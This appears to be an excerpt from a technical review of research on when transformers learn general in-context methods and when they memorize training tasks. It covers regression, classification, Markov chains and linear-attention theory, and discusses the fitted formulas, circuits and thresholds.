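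That crossing is the best evidence for the explanation, since the method does not force it to occur there. The rest of the curve fits less well. Above 32 tasks the LLC of the memorizing networks stops rising, although their task lists keep getting longer, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate dMMSE. Beyond the boundary no network ends at dMMSE, so the explanation has to assume, without a measurement, that dMMSE is complex enough there to keep networks at ridge.

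They also tracked the LLC during training. In some runs it jumps at about the step where the new-task loss is lowest, as it should if the network is switching to a more complex solution. With larger $M$ below the boundary, the jump is faint or absent, possibly because the LLC is falling in all the networks at that stage for other reasons.

### A formula for the mixture

Wurgaft and colleagues used the same idea to make numerical predictions. They trained small transformers on the urns, linear regression and classification, with $M$ from 4 to 4,096. In classification, the context contains noisy items with labels, and the network has to label a new noisy copy of one of them. The memorizing predictor ignores the context and looks the item up in its stored list, while the generalizing predictor copies the labels of similar items in the context. $M$ is the number of stored item-label pairs in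 this setting. Many of these pairs appear in one sequence, so a "task" is smaller than in regression.

They treat a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors:

$$f = p\, f_{\text{mem}} + (1-p)\, f_{\text{gen}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

The weight $p$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, and the whole theory is in the expression for $\eta$:

$$\eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

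$N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L(M)$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $K$ is the complexity of each predictor. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows during training, and the second is a fixed penalty for the longer description. When the two terms are equal, $p$ is one half.

The three fitted parameters adapt this balance to real networks:

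- $\alpha$ sets how far the value of extra training diminishes. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a network would need four times as many steps to gather twice the evidence.
- $\beta$ sets how steeply the penalty rises with complexity.
- $\gamma$ converts an advantage in loss into units of evidence.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these numbers to the transformers' predictions in 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $M$, and kept the other 20% for testing. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and dimension, each with 11 training runs. In regression the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average, and the fits were similarly close in the other two settings. They also computed how far each network had moved from the generalizing predictor towards the memorizing one. They had not used this measure in the fitting, and its correlation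 with $p$ was at least 0.98 in every setting.

### What is derived and what is fitted

The formula's overall form comes from Bayes' rule, which weighs evidence against prior probability. The details come from two assumptions. The first is that a network's loss falls as a power of training time, which leads to the factor $N^{1-\alpha}$. The second is that a predictor of complexity $K$ has a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K^{\beta}}$. Without the exponent $\beta$, this is a standard prior from the theory of computation. The exponent accounts for the difference between a predictor's complexity in general and its complexity for a transformer, and no theory gives its value.

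The loss advantage $\Delta L$ needs no fitting, because one can run both ideal predictors on the training tasks and compare their losses. Complexity is harder to measure, because the ideal measure, the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor, is impossible to compute. Wurgaft and colleagues instead wrote each predictor as a short Python program, attached any data it needs, compressed the result with four standard tools and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file grows with $M$ because it includes the table of tasks.

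A program that compresses to a small file may still be hard for a transformer to implement. In three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items, the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size, and the formula failed to predict that networks with few stored items would memorize them. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by 5 in those conditions. This made the fit good, though the formula still gave memorizing too little weight for some small $M$. Because they chose the correction after seeing the mismatch, it cannot count as support for their measure of complexity.

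The close fit depends on both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without $\beta$ the formula penalizes long lists much too heavily, and without $\alpha$ it predicts that networks memorize much too early. The held-out conditions mainly show that the formula interpolates well, since they come from the same grid of training times and task numbers as the fitted ones. The formula also needs new parameter values for each kind of network, so it cannot predict when an unfamiliar kind will start to memorize.

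The theory also doesn't explain how a network acquires ridge. At $N = 0$ the formula puts most of the weight on the generalizing predictor whenever the list of stored tasks is the more complex of the two, which would mean that an untrained network can already do regression well. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors describes the network well. Carroll and colleagues' version has a related gap. Its formula describes Bayesian inference over weights, while real training updates a single set of weights step by step, and they present the link between the two as a hypothesis.

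### How long memorization takes

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the training time at which a network is halfway from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}(M)^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

More tasks raise the penalty in the numerator and shrink the loss advantage in the denominator. The exponent is greater than 1, so it magnifies both effects. If $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, doubling the penalty and halving the advantage would make $N^*$ sixteen times as long. The formula therefore predicts that the time to memorization grows faster than linearly with $M$.

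Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with urns and found such growth. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but used 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The two longer runs are a more demanding test than the held-out conditions because they go well beyond the range of the ordinary runs. The prediction was right about the direction, but the last two networks memorized even more slowly than the formula implied.

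Raventós and colleagues found much slower growth, a factor of about 1.9 for four times as many tasks, but the results are compatible because the two groups timed different events and used different tasks. Raventós and colleagues timed the moment when a network is closest to ridge and starts to move away from it, while Wurgaft and colleagues timed the halfway point of that move. With more tasks, the move can start only a little later and still take far longer to complete. No one has yet measured both times in the same runs.

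### Does the switch always come?

Both versions of the explanation imply that a network with enough capacity will memorize any finite list of tasks if it trains long enough. In Carroll and colleagues' formula, the $n$ term eventually exceeds the $\log n$ term, however small the loss gap. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the evidence grows without limit while the penalty stays bounded. A task-diversity threshold would then mark only the longest list that networks memorize in the training time used.

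Carroll and colleagues did not see this, and they discuss four possible reasons without settling on one. The network may lack the capacity to represent a long list of tasks accurately enough to beat ridge. Their smaller networks did have slightly lower boundaries, though 2.65 million weights seem ample for a list of 362 vectors with 8 numbers each. The runs may also have been too short. But the network with 256 tasks reached its lowest new-task loss at step 29,700 of 150,000, so a network with slightly more tasks had plenty of time to begin moving away from ridge. It is less clear that it had time to finish, given how quickly the halfway time grows. The third possibility is that networks become less able to change as training goes on, and the fourth is that training does not follow the Bayesian rule.

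In Wurgaft and colleagues' runs with a constant learning rate, many networks moved towards the memorizing predictor but levelled off well short of it, whereas the formula predicts that they reach it. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes removed the plateau. In regression, this worked when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak but failed when it took 5,000. If such plateaus are permanent, a real threshold could exist for reasons that neither formula includes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* also proposes, for Markov chains, a value of $M$ above which networks never go on to memorize, partly because the delay before memorization appears to diverge.

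### One solution, partly learned

If ridge is a simplified dMMSE, as Turnbull and Simon propose, there are no two rival solutions to choose between. A short calculation makes their view plausible. If the noise is large, the exponential weights in dMMSE are nearly equal, and one can replace each exponential with the first terms of its series. For training tasks spread symmetrically around zero, the estimate becomes

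$$\hat w \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, C \sum_j y_j x_j, \qquad C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} w^{(i)} w^{(i)\top}.$$

This expression depends on the tasks only through their covariance matrix $C$. With many Gaussian tasks, $C$ is close to the identity matrix, so the expression is also the first approximation to ridge. The positions of the individual stored tasks enter through the later, more complicated terms.

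Turnbull and Simon worked this out for kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs and learns no internal features. As the number of training sequences grows, their kernel machines first learn the average training task, then an approximation to ridge, and finally the remaining terms of dMMSE. The loss on new tasks falls and then rises, as it does in transformers. Since these machines cannot form circuits, transience does not require competition between circuits.

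It could still be what happens in transformers, so their transformer experiments matter more here. They altered the training tasks to remove statistical structure beyond the mean and covariance while keeping $M$ the same, and memorization came substantially later. If $M$ alone set the delay, this change should have made no difference. The loss-complexity account might still explain the result, because altering the tasks may also reduce how much a network gains by memorizing them. The two views both have the network learn something simple before something complex, but they differ on whether the simple thing is a separate solution that the network later abandons.

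### Rivals that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines what the change consists of inside a network trained on one classification task. The researchers trained a transformer with two attention layers on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence shows two characters with their labels and then a third character to classify, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. Every class keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore either copy the label from the context or retrieve it from its weights.

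Singh and colleagues distinguished copying from remembering by swapping the two labels in the context. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, while a network that remembers gives the original label. Copying dominated early in training and remembering dominated at the end, with an overlap between about 3 million and 20 million sequences.

The network's final strategy used memorized pairs of characters and labels, but it worked only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context. The network was right 98.7% of the time when that label was present but attached to the wrong character, and did barely better than chance when the label was missing.

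Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the context and copy it to the output, but they use the first layer differently. During the copying phase, the first layer passes information from each character to the label that follows, so that the second layer can find the label next to a matching character. Later, each position in the first layer attends mainly to itself, and the second layer finds the label that the network has learned to associate with the character. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by exchanging parts of the network between stages of training. When they fixed the second layer in its final state, the first layer's changes still reproduced the whole course from copying to remembering. When they froze the first layer, the behaviour stopped changing.

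The shared layer may explain why the temporary strategy appears at all. Singh and colleagues found that copying could not emerge quickly on its own in their set-up. It depended on the slow development of the strategy that later displaced it, because that development helped to build the second layer. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". A comparison of loss and complexity does not account for how one solution can make another easier to reach.

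It also led to a way to prevent the switch. In the original task, the character to classify and its match in the context are usually different drawings from the same class. When Singh and colleagues made them the same drawing, remembering no longer had a long-run advantage, and the network kept copying from the context.

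## Markov chains: two thresholds with different causes

Transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before, can generalize first and memorize later, as they do in regression. With Markov chains, researchers can also look inside a network and see which predictor's circuit it has built. They have found two values of $M$, the number of training chains, at which the course of training changes. In the network studied most closely, the general method first appears at about 94 chains, but further training still replaces it with memorization. The general method becomes permanent only at about 7,000 chains, according to an extrapolation.

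### Four ways to predict the next state

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to predict each state of a Markov chain from the states before it, in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. They drew $M$ chains at random, with $M$ from 4 to 2,048, and kept them fixed throughout training. Each chain has 10 states and a $10 \times 10$ table of transition probabilities. For each training sequence, they picked one chain and ran it for 512 steps.

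The best general method counts pairs of neighbouring states. If the current state is $a$, it predicts that $b$ comes next with probability

$$\hat P(b \mid a) = \frac{m_{ab} + 1}{n_a + C},$$

where $m_{ab}$ is the number of times $b$ has followed $a$ in the context, $n_a$ is the number of times any state has followed $a$, and $C$ is the number of states. The added 1 is the prior's allowance for moves that have not occurred yet. A cruder general method ignores the current state and only counts how often each state has appeared.

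The memorizing predictor averages over the stored chains:

$$\hat P(b \mid a) = \pi_1 T^{(1)}_{ab} + \dots + \pi_M T^{(M)}_{ab}$$

Here $T^{(i)}_{ab}$ is the probability that stored chain $i$ moves from $a$ to $b$, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that chain $i$ produced the context. The full predictor estimates $\pi_i$ from the moves in the context. A cruder version estimates it by comparing how often each state appears in the context with how often chain $i$ visits that state in the long run.

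An invented example with three states, X, Y and Z, distinguishes the four strategies. One stored chain moves clockwise, from X to Y to Z and back to X, with probability 0.8. It stays put with probability 0.1 and moves anticlockwise with probability 0.1. The other stored chain has the clockwise and anticlockwise probabilities swapped. The context is X, Y, Z, X, Y, Z, X.

| Strategy | Next is X | Next is Y | Next is Z |
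|---|---|---|---|
| Count single states | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Count pairs | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Recognize the chain from single states | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Recognize the chain from pairs | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both stored chains visit the three states equally often, so single-state frequencies do not distinguish them and each gets half the weight. Pairs of consecutive states do distinguish them. All six moves go clockwise, and each is eight times as likely under the clockwise chain, so the odds in favor of that chain are $8^6$, or about 262,000 to 1.

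Chains drawn at random usually differ in their long-run frequencies, so recognizing them from single states works, but slowly. With 128 stored chains, an ideal predictor needs roughly 1,000 states of context to get the full benefit of this method, or roughly 100 if it uses pairs of states. Counting pairs without any stored chains catches up only at about 10,000 states. Memorizing therefore has a clear advantage on training chains at the context lengths used in these experiments.

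Park and colleagues measured how far each network's predicted transition table was from the true one. In networks trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as $M$ grew, then dropped abruptly at about 64 chains. Above that number, the networks did almost equally well on new chains and training chains. With 128 chains, the error on both kinds fell sharply at about step 600. It then rose again on new chains only, the same transience as in regression.

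They also reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly with a weighted mixture of the four strategies. The weights depended on $M$, the amount of training and the length of the context. Later work has shown much of how the network computes these predictions.

### The circuit that counts transitions

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy repeated the experiment with sequences of 256 states and up to a million training steps. Their transformer has two layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block that processes each position separately.

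All their networks began by counting single states. What came next depended on $M$:

| Number of chains | Later stages of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognizes chains from single states, then from pairs |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Counts pairs, then recognizes chains from pairs |
| Above about 7,000 (extrapolated) | Counts pairs and continues to do so |

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues tested one connection at a time. They replaced the signal it carried with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept only the connections that mattered and checked that the reduced network still worked.

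Networks that count pairs use an induction head, a circuit that researchers first identified in language models. In the example above, it would work as follows:

1. At every position, the first attention layer looks back one place and copies the previous state into a separate part of that position's vector. The second position now holds "Y, preceded by X".
2. At the last position, where the current state is X, the second attention layer looks for positions whose copied state is X. It finds the second and the fifth.
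3. It averages the states at those positions. Both are Y, so the average says that Y has always followed X.
4. The last feed-forward block turns this average into probabilities.

The circuit doesn't use a stored chain at any step, so it works equally well on chains that weren't in the training data. The trained networks did the same computation as the textbook version of the circuit, except that the information also passed through the first feed-forward block, which the textbook version doesn't need.

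This circuit forms suddenly, after a long period in which the loss barely moves. Copying the previous state and having the second layer search for that copy are each almost useless without the other. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer that learns little besides the strengths of these two operations. They found that weak regularities in the data strengthen each operation slightly, even before the other works. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which makes attending to the previous state slightly helpful. Both strengths grow slowly until they are large enough to reinforce each other, and then the loss drops.

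The calculation assumes an unlimited number of chains, so $M$ does not appear in it. In the full transformers, the time the circuit took to form also did not depend on $M$, as long as $M$ was above 94. The theory's predicted relationship between sequence length and waiting time held in the simplified model and in a somewhat fuller one, but failed with the main network's method of encoding positions.

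### The circuit that recognizes a stored chain

Networks that recognize chains from pairs also use the first attention layer to fetch the previous state, but the rest of the circuit is different. The first feed-forward block encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors:

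$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$$

The last feed-forward block then combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state to produce the transition probabilities of the chain the network has identified. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector because it indicates the current task to the later part of the network.

The clockwise and anticlockwise chains show why the encoding has to be nonlinear. If the code for a pair were the sum of a code for its first state and a code for its second, the average would depend only on how often each state appears, and the two chains would have the same task vector. The feed-forward block avoids this by giving "X then Y" a code that is not a sum of separate codes for X and Y.

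The strongest evidence that the network uses the task vector in this way comes from a swap. Gibson and colleagues ran the network on a sequence from one chain (chain 1) and saved the output of the second attention layer. They then ran it on a sequence from another chain (chain 2) and replaced that layer's output with the saved one. If the last block reads the task from this vector, the network should take the current state from the second sequence but apply the transition probabilities of chain 1. Its predictions matched those of an ideal predictor that does this. The reverse swap worked too.

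The swap shows that the last block uses the vector, but not what the vector contains. It could contain the identity of the chain or a summary of all the transitions so far. To find out which, the researchers trained linear decoders to recover each kind of information and compared the results with those for vectors optimized to carry one or the other. The vectors held the identity of the chain, at least when $M$ was small enough for their size, but not an especially good record of the transitions.

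The traced circuit is less complete for larger $M$. With 64 or 128 chains, the reduced network no longer performed well, and restoring more connections helped only gradually, though the swap still worked. With 128 chains the network generalizes before it memorizes, so the description of the final circuit is least certain in the range of $M$ where transience occurs.

This kind of circuit can generalize as well as memorize. A task vector with at least $10 \times 10 = 100$ numbers can hold a full table of transitions. Gibson and colleagues trained a small network that could form task vectors but not an induction head. It generalized when trained on unlimited chains but memorized when trained on few, even when the vector was large enough for the whole table. The number of tasks therefore affects how a network uses a circuit as well as which circuit it builds.

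### The threshold near 94: a race during training

Below about 94 chains, the induction head never forms. Gibson and colleagues attribute this to how fast the network learns each method. Memorizing the chains takes longer as the number of chains, $M$, grows, while forming the induction head takes about the same time for any $M$. If there are too few chains, the network memorizes them before the induction head has time to form.

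Being late matters because a circuit develops only if there are errors left for it to correct. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of the two circuits' predictions:

$$\hat P = \vartheta\, \hat P_{\text{gen}} + (1-\vartheta)\, \hat P_{\text{mem}}$$

Training moves $\vartheta$ towards the circuit that currently gives the correct next state the higher probability. The gradient on each circuit's weights is also proportional to that circuit's share of the mixture. A circuit that is slightly ahead therefore gains a larger share and learns faster, while the other gets a weaker training signal and can lose even if it would have predicted better once fully formed.

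At this threshold, the alternative to the induction head is the crude memorizer, which recognizes chains from single states. As $M$ grows, single-state frequencies identify chains less reliably, until even an ideal version of the crude memorizer has a higher loss than counting pairs. The threshold may therefore have a simpler explanation, in which the network adopts whichever of the two has the lower loss and speed plays no role.

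Gibson and colleagues tested the role of learning speed by making the induction head slower to learn. They reduced the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal strength, and trained for ten times as long to compensate. The network's architecture and its predictions for any given weights stayed the same, so neither method became better or worse. The threshold roughly doubled, which should not have happened if training simply produced the better predictor.

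Their second intervention sped up memorization by giving the last feed-forward block a label that identified the true chain, so the network no longer had to infer it from the context. The threshold rose about tenfold. This result fits the race but tests it less cleanly, because the label also lets the network reach a lower loss by memorizing. That advantage may explain part of the larger shift.

Each intervention affected the circuit it targeted. The label sped up memorization with few chains but did not change when the induction head formed with many chains. The weaker training signal delayed the induction head but not memorization.

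Near the threshold, a race should be close enough for small differences at the start to decide it. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. Some networks developed an induction head early, others had not developed one after 50,000 steps, and very few fell in between. The loss-complexity account of regression does not obviously explain this split, since the number of chains, the predictors and the amount of training were the same for all 64.

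It also differs from regression, where each increase in $M$ bends the training path a little further towards ridge. One possible reason is that an induction head is of little use until both its parts work, whereas a network can approach ridge gradually. No one has tested this explanation directly.

### An earlier race, with a formula for the threshold

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) introduced the idea of a race by mathematically analysing a simpler classification problem. Each of $M$ random items has a fixed label, $+1$ or $-1$. Every training sequence shows 100 labelled items, then repeats one of them without its label. The network can predict the missing label by remembering it or by copying it from the context. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' classification experiments, $M$ is the number of item-label pairs.

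Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. With far fewer than 10,000 pairs, it memorized the labels and never learned to copy. With far more pairs, it learned to copy and did not memorize, at least in runs of ordinary length.

For the theory, Nguyen and Reddy assumed that the two parts of the network do separate jobs and that their outputs add up. The feed-forward part memorizes. The attention part copies, and only two numbers describe its progress: how sharply it picks out the matching item, $\beta$, and how strongly the label it finds affects the output. Both grow at a rate proportional to

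$$\frac{c(t)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items in the context and $c(t)$ is the average probability that the memorizing part still gives to the wrong label. At the start $c$ is about one half, and it falls towards zero as the network memorizes. So although the two parts never interfere directly, memorization takes away the errors from which the attention part learns.

If copying has no effect on the output at the start, the network learns to copy when

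$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\, e^{-\beta_0} \;<\; 2\int_0^\infty c(t)\, dt .$$

The left side is the time copying would take without any memorization, and $\beta_0$ is the starting value of $\beta$. The right side measures how long memorization takes. Nguyen and Reddy had no theory for it, so they trained the feed-forward part separately on 500 to 50,000 pairs. The time grew as $M^{0.7}$, so ten times as many pairs took about five times as long.

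The time needed to learn copying is proportional to $N$, and the time needed to memorize is proportional to $M^{0.7}$, so under this condition the threshold should grow as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. Doubling the context length should raise the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. The measured exponent was 1.41 in the original transformer, which does not have the separation of jobs built in.

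The condition also explains why networks with the same data can end up differently. Because $\beta_0$ appears in an exponent, lowering it by 1 makes copying take 2.7 times as long. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with 9,666 pairs, close to the threshold. As the theory predicts, the networks learned to copy either fairly early or not at all, with few cases in between. The same pattern appeared later with 94 Markov chains.

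Another prediction was that the balance of labels in the context affects learning. In random contexts, the missing label is slightly more likely to be $+1$ if most of the visible labels are $+1$. This weak correlation initially pushes the attention part in the right direction, much as weak regularities do for the induction head. When Nguyen and Reddy removed the correlation by making every context contain exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more networks failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly.

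Transience has a different explanation in this problem than in regression. Copying and memorizing can both give the right label every time, so memorizing lacks the lasting advantage in accuracy that it has in regression. In the theory, copying fades only if a penalty on large weights acts on the attention part. Once the network has slowly memorized the labels, copying contributes too little to offset the penalty, and its weights shrink. With Markov chains, memorizing gives lower training loss than counting pairs, so training favors the switch even without such a penalty.

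The condition also covers limited capacity. If the network can never finish memorizing, $c(t)$ stays above zero, the integral is infinite, and the network always ends up copying. In these experiments the integral was finite, so the network had enough capacity to memorize all the labels, and speed alone set the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity may matter in other settings.

### The threshold near 7,000: a limit on storage and retrieval

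Between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first but does not last, because the network keeps improving on the training chains and eventually memorizes them. Gibson and colleagues propose that this stops above a certain $M$ because the network can no longer store so many chains and retrieve the right one. This limit corresponds to the task-diversity threshold in the regression experiments. The race, which sets the lower threshold near 94, determines only whether the general method appears at all.

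Nobody has observed the limit directly. The training loss keeps falling slowly for as long as training continues, so a network that has not memorized its chains might still do so later. Gibson and colleagues therefore estimated the limit in two ways.

They first measured the delay between the formation of the induction head and the moment when the training loss fell below that of an ideal pair counter, which is impossible without some memorization. The delay grew with $M$ approximately as

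$$\Delta\tau \propto (M^* - M)^{-2}, \qquad M^* \approx 7{,}000 .$$

Under this law, excluding the fit's offset, the delay is 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, 36 times as long with 6,000, and infinite at 7,000. Each point is the median of four runs. A delay that grows very steeply but stays finite could look much the same over a limited range of $M$, so the fit makes a permanent limit plausible but does not establish one.

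The other estimate counts memorized chains. Gibson and colleagues treated a chain as memorized if the network predicted it better than the ideal pair counter by more than a small margin, which they set using networks trained on unlimited chains. They fitted S-shaped curves to the number of memorized chains during training to estimate how many each network would eventually memorize. A network trained on up to about 256 chains should eventually memorize nearly all of them. Above that, the fraction memorized falls along a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

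This agrees reasonably well with 7,000, considering that it extrapolates twice, first in training time and then in $M$. A network with room for a fixed number of chains would stay full as more chains were added. So if the fraction really reaches zero, the network would have to lose chains that it could have stored in a smaller set. This could happen if it has difficulty telling so many chains apart and retrieving the right probabilities.

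Three parts of the circuit could set the limit: the block that encodes pairs, the task vector, and the block that decodes the vector into transition probabilities. To find out which one does, the researchers used the small network that can form task vectors but not an induction head. For each version of this network, they searched for the largest $M$ at which its training loss was still lower than that of ideal pair counting.

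- Making the encoder deeper, with two hidden layers instead of one, hardly changed the limit.
- Larger task vectors raised it steeply. The growth was roughly exponential for vectors of fewer than 100 numbers, though not at a constant rate.
- Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered it by a factor of about ten.

Encoding the pairs is therefore easy for the network. The limit arises either because the task vector runs out of room or because the decoder cannot turn the vector back into the right probabilities. Gibson and colleagues favor the decoder explanation but call it only likely. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the race, since it comes from a simplified network whose standard decoder has one more hidden layer than the corresponding block of the full transformer. Nobody has shown that enlarging that block in the full transformer moves the limit near 7,000.

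A rough count of weights still makes a capacity limit plausible. The transformer has about 91,000 weights. A chain with 10 states has 90 independent transition probabilities, so a list of 1,000 chains contains 90,000 numbers, and a list of 7,000 contains 630,000. The network could store that many numbers only very inaccurately, and a sufficiently inaccurate copy of the right chain predicts worse than counting.

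In Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment, by contrast, the network never memorized some lists of tasks, even though it had ample room for them. The limit for Markov chains may therefore apply only to small networks with tasks that take a lot of room to store. It does not settle the dispute over whether memorization always returns in networks with room for the whole list.

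## Two models in which the threshold can be calculated

In two simplified settings, researchers can calculate how many training tasks a network needs to learn in context, a number that earlier experiments could find only by training many networks. In the first, a stripped-down attention layer learns regression. It needs about as many tasks as the task vectors have dimensions, and above that number more data never makes it memorize. In the second, a transformer predicts the words of documents drawn from a list of topics. If the list is long enough, the transformer learns the general method first, but it switches to memorized topics once there is enough data. The two models lead to opposite answers on whether memorization always returns, which the regression and Markov-chain experiments left open.

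### A network whose trained weights have a formula

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a single attention layer without the softmax. The layer receives $\ell$ examples and a new input $x$, and predicts only the target of $x$. After dropping the weights that do not affect this prediction, and setting one further group to zero on grounds of symmetry, they were left with

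$$\hat y = x^\top A\left(\frac{d}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} y_j x_j\right) + (x \cdot b)\,\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} y_j^2 .$$

Training adjusts the $d \times d$ matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. The inputs have variance $1/d$ in each direction, so the sum in the large brackets is a rough estimate of the hidden vector $w$ that improves as the context gets longer. If $A$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero, the layer uses this estimate, which works for any task.

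The prediction is a linear function of the network's $d^2 + d$ learned weights, so fitting them to the training sequences with a small penalty on large weights is a ridge regression. This regression has an exact solution, which let Lu and colleagues write down the trained network without simulating the training.

They then let the dimension $d$ grow and kept three ratios fixed:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ell}{d}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{M}{d}, \qquad \tau = \frac{n}{d^2},$$

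where $n$ is the number of training sequences. The context has to grow with $d$ because a vector of $d$ unknowns takes about $d$ examples to estimate. The number of tasks has to grow with $d$ because it takes about $d$ vectors to show how the tasks are spread over $d$ dimensions. The number of sequences has to grow with $d^2$ because that is roughly how many weights there are to fit. In this limit the random differences between training sets average out, and the errors on training tasks and new tasks become definite functions of the three ratios, the noise and the penalty. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic and still lack a full proof, but simulations with 100 dimensions agree with the formulas.

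### Double descent

More training sequences do not always help this network. With many tasks, long contexts and a vanishing penalty, its error on new tasks is

$$1 - \tau + \frac{\rho}{1-\tau} \quad (\tau < 1), \qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau - 1} \quad (\tau > 1),$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and the targets have a variance of about 1. If $\rho = 0.01$, the error falls to 0.20 at $\tau = 0.9$, climbs to 1.01 at $\tau = 0.99$ and becomes infinite at $\tau = 1$. After that it falls again, to 0.11 at $\tau = 1.1$ and 0.02 at $\tau = 2$. Statisticians call this pattern double descent.

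The peak occurs where the number of sequences equals the number of weights, which is 10,000 for 100 dimensions. With fewer sequences, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the penalty selects one with small weights. At the peak, only one setting fits, and it needs very large weights because it has to fit the noise too. With more sequences, no setting fits perfectly, and the noise averages out. A stronger penalty flattens the peak.

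Lu and colleagues found the same peak in full transformers trained repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences. The number of sequences at the peak grew as $d$ to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, depending on the architecture, and the theory predicts 2. Double descent results from too few sequences and occurs even when the number of tasks is unlimited, so they do not expect it when every training step uses fresh sequences, as in the experiment of Raventós and colleagues.

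### Why the transition lies at one task per dimension

A short calculation shows what the layer learns about its training tasks. With unlimited sequences from $M$ tasks spread evenly around zero, the best matrix is approximately

$$A \approx C\,(C + qI)^{-1}, \qquad q = \frac{1+\rho}{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training tasks and $q$ is the error variance of the rough estimate. The matrix keeps most of the estimate in directions where the training tasks vary a lot and shrinks it where they vary little. Nothing else about the list of tasks enters the formula.

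If $M$ is smaller than $d$, the training vectors have no component in some directions. The layer learns to ignore those directions, which is right for the training tasks because the estimate contains only error there. But on average, a fraction $1 - M/d$ of a new task's squared length lies in those directions, and the layer discards all of it.

Lu and colleagues measured the transition by the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. When contexts are long and sequences plentiful, with $c = \tau/\alpha$ held fixed, the gap becomes

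$$(1-\kappa)\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) \quad (\kappa < 1), \qquad 0 \quad (\kappa > 1).$$

For small $\rho$ and moderate $c$, this nearly equals the lost fraction $1 - M/d$. With shorter contexts, the corner at $M = d$ is rounded and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$. The gap for dMMSE shrinks far more slowly, because a list must be exponentially long in $d$ to approximate the full Gaussian.

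In 8 dimensions, this transition comes at about 8 tasks, whereas the crossing test put the threshold for a transformer at about $2^{14}$. Both numbers grow in proportion to the dimension. For the transformer, the 2023 measurements in 8, 16 and 32 dimensions all come to about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The constants differ so much because the two thresholds mark different events. With 9 tasks in 8 dimensions, the tasks cover every direction, but a transformer can still learn that only those nine points are possible, which linear attention cannot.

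Lu and colleagues also trained transformers with softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap fell almost to zero at slightly fewer than one task per dimension. This could still be consistent with a threshold in the thousands, because the networks trained on only $10d^2$ sequences. In 20 dimensions, that is 4,000 sequences, or 200 for each of 20 tasks. The networks treated old and new tasks alike after that much data, but they might not have with more.

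### Related calculations

Wu, Zou and colleagues had already studied linear attention in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2024). According to Lu and colleagues, this line of work shows that nearly optimal error is possible in certain cases despite limited training data and context. Such a result shows that some number of tasks is enough. Locating a transition also requires the error when there are too few tasks, which can be calculated from the formulas for the joint limit.

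*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* solves the whole course of training for linear attention of ordinary, finite size. Its training set contains one sequence per task, so the number of tasks and the number of sequences cannot vary separately. When the model is trained on 10 tasks, its loss on new tasks therefore rises through ordinary overfitting, as 110 weights fit 10 sequences almost perfectly. This resembles transience only in the shape of the loss curve. Without weight decay, the error peaks when the number of sequences equals $d^2$, as it does for Lu and colleagues.

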